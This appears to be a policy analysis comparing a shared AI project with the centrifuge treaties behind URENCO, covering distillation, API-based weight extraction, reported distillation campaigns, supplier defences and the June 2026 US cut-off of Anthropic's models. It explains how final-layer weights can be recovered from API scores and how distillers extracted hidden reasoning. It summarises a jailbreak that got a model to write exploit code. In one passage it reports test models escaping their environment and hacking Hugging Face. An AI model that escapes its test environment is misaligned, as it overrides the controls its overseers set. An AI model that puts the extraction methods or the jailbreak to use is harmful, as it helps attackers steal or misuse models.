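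The argument about yes-or-no value is much stronger against comparing AI with bombs than against comparing it with centrifuges. Countries buy enrichment by the separative work unit (SWU), more of it is worth more, and better centrifuges make it cheaper. In this respect, an enrichment customer is much like an AI customer.

The argument about withholding is stronger. A joint project could withhold its weights for as long as they stayed secret, so a black-box arrangement doesn't need the whole world's chips to be under control. But others would soon offer a substitute for what the project withheld. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag of open models behind the best closed ones at about three months for some capabilities, and elsewhere in the same memo at more than six months overall. By contrast, nobody publishes a centrifuge design that is half a year behind ETC's. The project would have to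 keep improving its model to have anything worth withholding, even if nobody copied the model through distillation, which needs only its answers.

The greatest difficulty in copying the treaties' limits on use is that AI has so many uses. An inspector's detector can show whether the gas in a pipe is fit for a reactor or a bomb, but no measurement of the machine running an AI model shows whether the model is helping with a tax return, a vaccine or a cyberattack. A peaceful-use clause for a shared model would have to depend on reading members' requests, which the supplier can't do in an air-gapped deployment, or on trusting members to comply.

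## Does withholding the weights keep the model's abilities from spreading?

Withholding the weights only partly keeps a model's abilities from spreading. It stops anyone but the supplier from running or altering that model. But users can save the model's answers and train another model on them, and the new model will pick up some of the original's ability.

Enrichment customers can't do anything similar. A power company can measure the isotopes in the uranium it receives, and a good laboratory may be able to infer what kind of process enriched it. Neither can tell from the uranium what the rotor is made of or how the manufacturer keeps it stable, and the company can't use the uranium to enrich more. A model's answers, by contrast, are worked examples of the skill the customer is paying for. If a ministry has a model repair a thousand faulty programs, it can keep the repairs as examples to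 learn from.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. The developer puts questions to the teacher, collects the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until it answers in much the same way. The student is not a copy of the teacher, because it has its own weights and often a different size and structure. Companies regularly distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The current dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission.

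The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable for this because recent models write it out at length before they answer, and a student trained on it can learn the method as well as the result. Suppliers therefore usually show users a summary of the reasoning and hide the full text.

### Recovering weights through an API

Someone who recovered the weights through the API would have the model itself. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this was possible to a small extent. To choose the next fragment of a word, a language model multiplies its internal state, a long list of numbers, by a matrix called the final layer. The result is a score for every fragment in its vocabulary:

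scores = W · h, where h is the internal state and W is the final layer

Suppose h has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 fragments. Across any number of requests, the 50,000 scores can vary in only 2,048 independent directions. Anyone who obtains enough sets of scores can count these directions to find the size of h, and can reconstruct W up to an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of a GPT-3.5 model would cost less than $2,000.

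The method stops at the final layer, and the researchers saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. In GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published in 2020, the final layer has about 0.6 billion of the 175 billion weights, or 0.35%. OpenAI and Google responded by restricting the API features the method had used.

The campaigns that American companies uncovered in 2026 targeted answers and reasoning instead. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published that September, the operators manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users. They didn't break the company's encryption or compromise a database.

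### How much ability the student gains

Two experiments from early 2025 trained the same open model, Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, on another model's output. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), put about 59,000 questions to one of Google's Gemini models and trained Qwen on 1,000 of the answers, including their reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors, which would cost a few tens of dollars to rent for that long. DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, used about 800,000 examples from its own model R1, whose reasoning it could see in full.

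The table compares them on AIME, a competition mathematics exam with 30 questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Examples from a teacher | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 27% | 49% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 57% | 60% |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | about 800,000 | 73% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher of the model above | – | 80% | 72% |

A thousand examples produced more than half of the gain in mathematics and most of the gain in science. The comparison is rough, because the two students had different teachers and some of s1's improvement came from a technique that makes the model think longer during the test. Even so, a small, well-chosen set of answers can evidently produce much of the improvement.

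DeepSeek's student closed about 86% of the gap to its teacher in mathematics and about 58% in science. This is probably because competition problems depend mostly on method, whereas science questions also require facts, and the student, with 32 billion weights, can hold fewer facts than R1, with 671 billion. A student's size also limits what it can learn. DeepSeek trained a model with only 1.5 billion weights on the same examples, and it scored about 29% on the mathematics exam.

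Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has since measured how much the full reasoning adds. It trained students on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the student that saw the full reasoning scored 80.4% and the one that saw summaries scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems. The article doesn't give the student's score before training, so the figures show how much the full reasoning added over summaries, but not how much distillation added overall. They do show that a student trained only on summaries can still be a capable programmer.

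OpenAI ran a similar comparison on computer security, and student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Anthropic reports that a distilled student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers it learned from contain little about those subjects (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). If so, a supplier can't contain those abilities just by refusing questions about them. But both companies want governments to act against distillation, and nobody outside Anthropic has tested the student it describes.

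Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). The article describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages. The researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

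### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In its first public account of the problem, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

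In June Anthropic wrote to two American senators about Alibaba. The letter counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). The September report on misuse named seven companies and gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
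|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. The counts also include exchanges that were not training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic found that Moonshot kept at least some of the answers for training.

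Anthropic doesn't say what these campaigns cost. If an exchange cost five cents on average, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million at full price. That is very little for a company developing leading models, though it would also have to pay for training. Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies harvested, but doesn't say how many fewer.

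Anthropic identified the companies from its own records, such as network addresses and request metadata. In some cases other firms confirmed what it saw. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence.

### How much distillation explains

American officials make a much larger claim, that distillation is the main source of China's progress. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from September, the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI write that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) took billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

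The agencies' evidence for this is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which shows how hard the companies tried but not how much they gained. Their claim that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it took between late 2024 and mid-2025 is also hard to follow, because the models they list as sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those came out in August and September 2025, after that period and well after R1's release in January. The claim could be true only of later versions of DeepSeek's models.

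China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The second point is correct, but it doesn't answer the charge that the companies used false accounts to get around the suppliers' terms.

Reuters found a similar disagreement among people closer to the work. An American official said Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official has reason to overstate the role of distillation, and the insiders have reason to understate it. The insiders' account fits the 2025 experiments better, since the student in those experiments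 started as an already good open model and still ended up behind its teacher.

The next year should help settle this. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic estimates that its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If other American suppliers achieve the same and distillation is the main source of Chinese progress, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027.

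### The suppliers' defences

**Identity checks.** Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the distillers went through resellers with networks of false accounts, stolen cards and stolen customer credentials. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. OpenAI closes thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of linked accounts a week, according to a report in the Chinese technology press, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). But the supplier has to find each network first. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

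Anthropic imposes tighter limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and since 24 September it has charged for most of the requests it blocks. This makes large campaigns slower and more expensive. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A busy software company might send as many, so a limit low enough to stop Alibaba would also affect ordinary customers. Someone sending only 59,000 questions through many accounts would stay under almost any limit.

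Of these defences, hiding the model's reasoning has improved the most. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI chose the attacks used in the test, so new methods may do better. Anthropic has added software that recognises extraction attempts and wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong, so hiding it lets the process run for longer.

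OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. However, distillation isn't illegal in itself, and American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation as of June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A supplier can close an account for breaking the terms, but it is unlikely to recover what a Chinese company has already learned.

The American agencies also recommend that suppliers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. That might be acceptable against an account opened with a stolen card. A joint project could hardly do it to a member government that was paying for the model, because if its suspicion were wrong, it would be giving a partner bad answers without telling it. Members would probably want the same protection against unequal treatment that ETC's customers have.

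All of these measures cost the supplier money. Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away, 许 reports. A joint project without a profit motive could accept that loss more easily. It would still depend on other suppliers' defences, because distillers go where the defences are weakest. Zhipu gave up trying to distill the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's.

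### Would a treaty partner be easier to hold to a ban?

A treaty partner would be much easier to identify than an account holder. It couldn't return under a false name, and the project would know roughly how much it normally uses the model. The project could also require the partner's staff to have clearance, as staff at ETC's sites do. A partner caught distilling would have more to lose than an account holder, since it could be denied later versions of the model and damage its relations with the other members.

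Restricted models provide some evidence for this. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the public. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because distillers could get at other strong models more easily, and Anthropic might have missed a careful attempt by an approved user.

However, a partner with many legitimate users could hide distillation among their requests. Suppose a member government has 3 million staff, as many as the American defence department's AI platform serves, and each sends ten requests a day. That is 30 million requests a day, so Alibaba's exchanges from May to July would equal about five days of the member's ordinary traffic. The 59,000 questions behind s1 would be 0.2% of a single day's. Software that wrongly blocked one request in a thousand would stop 30,000 legitimate requests a day.

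Contractors, universities and companies would probably use the model too, and any of them could save its answers and distil it without the member government's involvement. SenseTime, one of the seven companies in Anthropic's report, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude that intermediaries had recorded. Khan also got access to centrifuge designs through a contractor. A government can promise that its own ministries won't distil the model, but it would need domestic law and inspections to make the same promise for everyone else it gives access.

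Punishing a partner is also harder than punishing a customer. Anthropic can ban 5,000 false accounts and lose only their fees. A joint project that expelled a member would lose that member's money, and perhaps its chip-making equipment, and would have to justify the expulsion to the others. If the evidence were a statistical pattern in the member's requests, the member could plausibly deny wrongdoing. The project might well give a quiet warning instead of expelling the member.

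In a sealed deployment the project might not see the requests at all, so it would have to rely on the member's own records.

### Compared with the duty not to copy centrifuges

To break the rules against copying centrifuges, an operator would normally have to do something that running the plant doesn't require, such as opening a casing, measuring a rotor or taking a part off the site. Suppliers and regulators can watch for those acts, and the missing component at Eunice led to a citation.

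Someone who distils a model sends requests and saves the answers, as an honest user does. A ban on distillation therefore has to cover what members do with the answers in training runs on their own computers. To enforce it, the project would need to know what data its members had trained on.

Watermarking the shared system's text might help reveal whether a member had trained another model on it. Sander and colleagues, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), showed that if one model's text carries a faint statistical pattern, a second model trained on that text picks up traces of it. They could detect the traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text carried the pattern. Inspectors do something similar when they wipe surfaces in an enrichment plant to check for uranium particles that shouldn't be there. The test would work best if inspectors had access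 to the suspected model, and a member that expected it might be able to remove the pattern from the text before training on it.

The peaceful-use clauses are harder to carry over. An AI treaty could cover every model trained on the shared model's answers, much as the Washington Agreement covers both uranium from Eunice and the plutonium made with it. Such a clause would be useful, since Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). But the obligation would soon be impossible to trace, because saved answers can be copied without limit and a model trained on them can be used to train another. Uranium is easier to track because it can be weighed at each step and a reactor uses it up.

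Models can also be copied faster than centrifuges. China took 13 years after its first Russian plant to open a commercial plant with its own centrifuges, while a developer can distil a new model within months of its release. The distilled model is worth less, though, because it starts out behind its teacher and falls further behind when the supplier releases the next one.

The URENCO partners gave up all commercial use of centrifuges outside the partnership, so they did not rely on a ban on copying among themselves. Members of an AI project could similarly promise not to build competing models. The others could check this by looking for large training runs, and would not have to prove where the training data came from. Members with their own AI companies would probably refuse, and the check would miss small runs such as the one for the s1 model, which took about seven GPU-hours.

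## Can partners rely on access that the supplier controls and can watch?

Partners can't fully rely on such access today. A government can make a supplier shut down an API within hours, as the United States did in June 2026, and the supplier can normally read every request it receives. ETC's customers are in a safer position because their centrifuges keep running without ETC's permission, and ETC doesn't learn who buys their uranium. A treaty could reduce both risks for a shared AI system, but it would have to bind the government of the country where the computers are.

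### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software, which is useful both for repairing it and for attacking it. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access to the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, under Project Glasswing. On 2 June it offered places to about 150 more in over 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

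Some accounts mistakenly say that Europe received Mythos 5 that day and lost it ten days later, but the model didn't come out until 9 June, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had only an offer of access. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, names ENISA and NATO among the recipients. However, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. The order therefore stopped ENISA from getting access that it was still negotiating.

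On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department order to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

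The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The administration complained that Anthropic hadn't taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

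Some early users kept access to Mythos Preview, which the order didn't mention. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity firm Dragos and the network company Cisco both confirmed this. They were using a model on Anthropic's computers, just as the users of Mythos 5 had been, so they kept access only because of how the government had worded its letter. ENISA got no such exemption and learned that it could no longer join, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

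Access came back in stages:

- **26 June:** The Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".
- **30 June:** The department lifted the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned worldwide. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic discussed its international partners with the government.
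- **10 September:** The European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)).

The order lasted 18 days, but ENISA waited 100 days from the June announcement. Talks over the terms and Washington must each account for some of that delay, but nobody has published enough to show how much.

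Lutnick's letter of 30 June allowed the department to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Washington's role has since grown. In July two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and bodies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved companies' releases. In October the administration still hadn't published its framework for new models, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the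 Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Is a request to a model an export?

When ETC ships a centrifuge to New Mexico, technology clearly crosses a border. An API user receives only an answer, and it is unclear under American law whether that counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the order's legal basis and finds it doubtful.

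The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. The regulation it cited covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. For foreigners inside the United States, the department also had to show a "release" of technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The department has said in the past that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

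The government's best reply is distillation, because a user who collects enough answers can transfer some of the model's ability. In response, the essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. People can reverse engineer a program from its machine-readable form, but the rules still don't count showing that form to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This comparison is weaker than it looks because reverse engineering a program is slow, while a developer can distil a much better model from a thousand answers.

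If a request to a shared AI system counts as an export, members that accept API-only access could face the same licensing as if they had asked for the weights, and one government could withdraw the licence. The governments behind URENCO's American plant resolved a similar question by agreeing in their treaty that European access to the plant's data does not count as communicating Restricted Data. A treaty on shared AI could likewise state that members' requests need no export licence.

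### What an 18-day interruption would do

If ETC and URENCO had cut off their customers for the same 18 days, a power company that buys enrichment would hardly have noticed. A large reactor needs 15 to 17 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, so 18 days' worth is about 0.8 tonnes, or half a standard cylinder. The reactor refuels only every year or so, and the company can keep a spare load in a warehouse. At the $200 spot price, the enrichment for a full year's reserve for one reactor costs $20 million to $24 million, plus the cost of the uranium.

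The operator of a black-box plant would have noticed even less, unless it was waiting for new machines or needed ETC's technicians for a repair. In a much longer break, the plant would lose capacity only as machines failed. If, for illustration, 1% of machines failed each year and none were replaced, the plant would still have about 90% of its capacity after ten years.

Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 the same evening, and saved answers would not cover new questions. A closer equivalent to a uranium stockpile would be an open model on the partner's own chips, ready to take over if the service stops. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends keeping open-weight models as a fallback and buying strategic inventories of advanced chips. Chips that a partner already owns resemble installed centrifuges, because a later embargo would stop the partner from adding more but not from running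 those it has. A joint project could go further and place a sealed copy of its own model in each member country, with a key that works if the main service stops.

However, an API customer can change suppliers much faster than an enrichment plant can. Orano would need years to replace ETC's machines at Tricastin, but a company that has tested a second model can switch to it in a day. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes how ENISA benefited from having a second supplier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the agency had access to it within about a week.

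Both of those suppliers are American, though, so using a second one protects a partner against one company's decisions but not against the US government's. OpenAI had also limited the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. A supplier's own decisions can affect access too. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs cut off their staff in Hong Kong from Anthropic's models, reportedly because of Anthropic's terms of use (Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*).

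### Why a partner needs the next version

Models become outdated much faster than centrifuges, so a partner can fall behind even if its access never stops. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about two months and had version 5.1 by September. ENISA received Mythos 5 but not 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos, did not get 5.1 either, according to an insider.

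For software defence, the delay does harm. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and expected that some might release them without safeguards. Defenders had until then to repair their systems, and ENISA's 100-day wait used up between a quarter and a little over half of that time.

A right to "the model" would therefore be of little use unless it also covered later versions. A partner would also want each new version on the same day as everyone else, since a supplier could keep its promise of access while always leaving some members a version behind.

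### Treaty terms that would carry over

The centrifuge treaties contain several terms that would help, though most need adapting because an API is a continuing service.

| Term | For centrifuges | For a shared API |
|---|---|---|
| Duration and notice | 30 years, with at least a year's notice to leave | The same, plus a ban on suspending a member without notice |
| Entitlement to supply | Orano and URENCO may buy what their own enrichment needs | A guaranteed volume of use, and every new version |
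| Non-discrimination | ETC must treat customers in the four countries equally | The same version, filters and waiting time for all members |
| Government veto | Any member can block a transfer outside the group | A veto over new members, but not over service to existing ones |
| Surviving duties | Secrecy and peaceful use outlast the agreement | The same for saved answers, plus a duty on the supplier to protect and delete members' requests |

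The veto needs the most care. In ETC, one government's refusal can stop the next delivery but doesn't affect centrifuges that are already running. If the same unanimity rule covered the daily running of an API, any member could shut off any other. The project could instead require all the other members to agree before suspending one. It would still need a faster procedure for emergencies, such as an attack using a stolen account, and could limit that procedure to the account concerned.

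Duties that survive a member's exit would also have to protect that member's secrets. In the centrifuge treaties, these duties mostly protect the supplier's secrets after the host leaves. When a member leaves an API project, the supplier still holds the member's secrets in the form of old requests.

Commercial contracts can supply some of the missing detail. Spencer Fane advises customers to ask for fee reductions that grow with the length of a suspension, help in moving to another model, and prompt warning of any pending government order. These terms would compensate the customer but wouldn't restore the service, because Anthropic can't promise that the Commerce Department won't intervene. Governments would have to make that promise, as they did for centrifuges. Even then, the promise may be limited, because the Treaty of Cardiff lets a government block arbitration by citing security, which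 was also the American reason in June.

The project could also reduce the risk physically, by running copies of the model in two or three member countries under joint control. An order from one government would then stop only the copies on its own territory. However, people could steal the weights from more places, and API-only access is meant to reduce the risk of theft.

### What the supplier learns from its customers

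ETC has to know how many machines a customer wants and when, and it collects data on how they perform. But its owners must not tell it who buys the uranium or at what price, and a centrifuge cannot record which power station the uranium is for.

An API's owner receives the content of each request, which may include a draft law, a patient's records or the source code of a tax system. Encryption in transit protects the request from eavesdroppers, but the supplier's computers ordinarily have to decrypt it before the model can answer.

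In the first weeks, about 50 Glasswing partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 each. Supplier monitoring matters to a government because a log of such work lists weak points, some of which will still be open to attack, since flaws take longer to fix than to find. ENISA's negotiations included how far the American company's access to EU systems would extend, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

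Suppliers have good reasons to keep records. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study and stop jailbreaks, though it says the change has real downsides with customers. Without records, a supplier would find it much harder to notice an attack spread over hundreds of harmless-looking requests, or to catch a member distilling the model.

The records may also interest the supplier's government. To end the June controls, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity. It says it promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, and to show them its threat reports before publication. It did not promise to hand over customers' requests. But security work often looks like an attack, and in June Anthropic understood the disputed jailbreak to consist essentially of asking the model to read some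 code and fix its flaws. Anthropic could mistakenly report a foreign agency to Washington for testing its own network.

### Could encryption hide the requests?

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The supplier would return an encrypted answer that only the user could read. This would solve the problem in principle, but it requires so much more calculation that it has been impractical for large models.

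Confidential computing is more practical. In a sealed deployment it hides the supplier's weights from the partner, and on the supplier's own machines it can hide the partner's requests and the answers from the supplier, including its administrators. The partner's software first checks the signed fingerprint of the program in the machine's protected area, then encrypts the request so that only that program can read it.

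API access also shifts the vulnerability from the supplier to the partner, because the supplier keeps the machine in its own building and could attack the hardware. The partner has to trust the supplier or inspect the site. A company that sells to thousands of customers would risk its reputation by attacking the hardware, but a government with legal power over the company might consider the risk worthwhile.

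Hidden requests would still have to pass the misuse checks. Anthropic's checks are small AI models, called classifiers, that read a conversation as it happens and block dangerous requests. They could run inside the protected area and send out only an alert. Members could use the fingerprint to verify that the approved classifier was running, and requests that passed it would leave no readable record.

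Someone would still have to read the alerts, because even an accurate classifier would flag thousands of innocent requests a day in a large member's traffic. An AI project could adapt the screening procedure in the American centrifuge agreements by having a cleared official from the member country read the flagged requests first and pass on only those that fit an agreed definition of misuse. The project could audit a sample to check that the official wasn't hiding anything.

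This would work better for spotting attacks than distillation, because each distillation request looks harmless. To find distillation, the project would need to look for patterns across many accounts. Request counts and timings might be enough, and the project could collect them without reading any text.

### Who gains from what use reveals

Even harmless requests are valuable in bulk, because a developer can learn from them which tasks people want done and where the model fails, and can train the next version on them. If members pay for a model and also supply the data used to improve it, they will want to share in the improvement.

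The Treaty of Cardiff provides for centrifuge improvements to be passed back to ETC, for the benefit of both owners. This is tolerable because a better way of running a cascade reveals nothing about the customers' business. An AI project would have to separate lessons about how well the system works from the content of members' requests. It could collect error rates and ratings by default, and use the text of requests only with the member's consent.

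Members could also improve the model without handing over their data. In federated training, each site trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. Brookings describes this as a way for competing industrial firms to pool factory data without it leaving the plant. This is harder to do if the supplier withholds the weights, because each site's copy would have to be sealed. The weight changes can also reveal something about the site's data.

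When a private company learns from members' requests, its shareholders and other customers gain, and so may a rival firm that uses the same model. In a jointly owned project the members gain, but a member that uses the model heavily would contribute more and could reasonably ask for a lower price.

### Three positions on dependence

The June order intensified an existing debate about how far countries without leading AI companies should depend on American ones. Participants disagree mainly about how much the newest models matter and how reliable the United States will be.

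Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and Andersson Lipcsey, of Accelerate Europe, argued in August for a partnership of mid-sized economies that would build its own models. They think a country such as Sweden must otherwise either depend on foreign systems or avoid them and fall behind. They also argue that access gives a country no influence over how developers train and test a model. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They argue that a customer can't prevent such incidents, whereas a member of a partnership could help decide which behaviour the training rewards.

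They admit that joint ownership wouldn't automatically make the project careful, and that Europe has about a tenth of the working AI computing power of the United States. New methods let data centres in different countries train one model together, but nobody has yet shown that the newest ones work at the scale of the largest models. Their partnership would resemble the Treaty of Almelo, whose members own the technology, more than the agreement that brought URENCO to New Mexico.

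Brookings favours managing dependence, because it thinks no middle power can match the United States or China at every level. It recommends that countries pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, while each keeps control of its own applications. They would keep using American models but make sure they could move their data and software elsewhere. They would focus their own effort on hospitals, power grids, ports and similar systems, where it matters which country's law binds the operator. Europe, Japan and South Korea also make equipment and memory chips that the American industry needs. Brookings thinks this gives both sides a reason for restraint but advises against using it as a threat.

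The third option is a full attempt to match the leading American companies. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, priced it at about $500 billion over four years. Of that, $275–300 billion is for some 3 million advanced chips, with data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. He calls his chip figures rough. He offers the plan partly to show how unlikely it is, and still thinks that secure access deals and mutual dependence offer the best outcome. But he no longer dismisses the attempt, because in June the United States cut off its allies without considering the effect on them.

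Current European and Japanese plans are far smaller. The EU hopes its programme for large AI data centres will raise €30 billion of public and private money, about 7% of Leicht's total. Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 advanced chips, less than 1% of Leicht's number, though they are a newer type. The chips come from Nvidia, an American company, so even a country that trains its own models depends on Washington for more chips.

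The June episode supports part of each position. It confirmed that access to American models can stop without warning, but most customers could use a slightly weaker model in the meantime and got Fable back within three weeks. For ordinary office work, managed dependence with a tested fallback looks adequate and much cheaper than $500 billion. Cyber defence is harder, because a lag of a few months can decide who finds a flaw first.

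The United States already divides its enrichment this way. It uses URENCO's uranium for power stations and plans to use American centrifuges for defence. In the same way, middle powers could use American models for most purposes and jointly build one for the few that can't tolerate an interruption. This would save money only if a smaller, specialised model were good enough for those uses. There is little reason to expect that from Mythos, which finds software flaws so well but is the same general-purpose model that Anthropic sells to the public as Fable.

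Any partnership would also have to keep its members. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because the United States could offer each a separate deal. Washington has already shown Britain that it can withhold and restore access to American models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that in October Washington reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced models. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which the government may never have sent, telling countries that if they join Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, they cannot take part in "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. The Almelo governments accepted a comparable restriction when they gave up commercial centrifuge work outside URENCO, but each received an equal share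 of the company and a veto in return.
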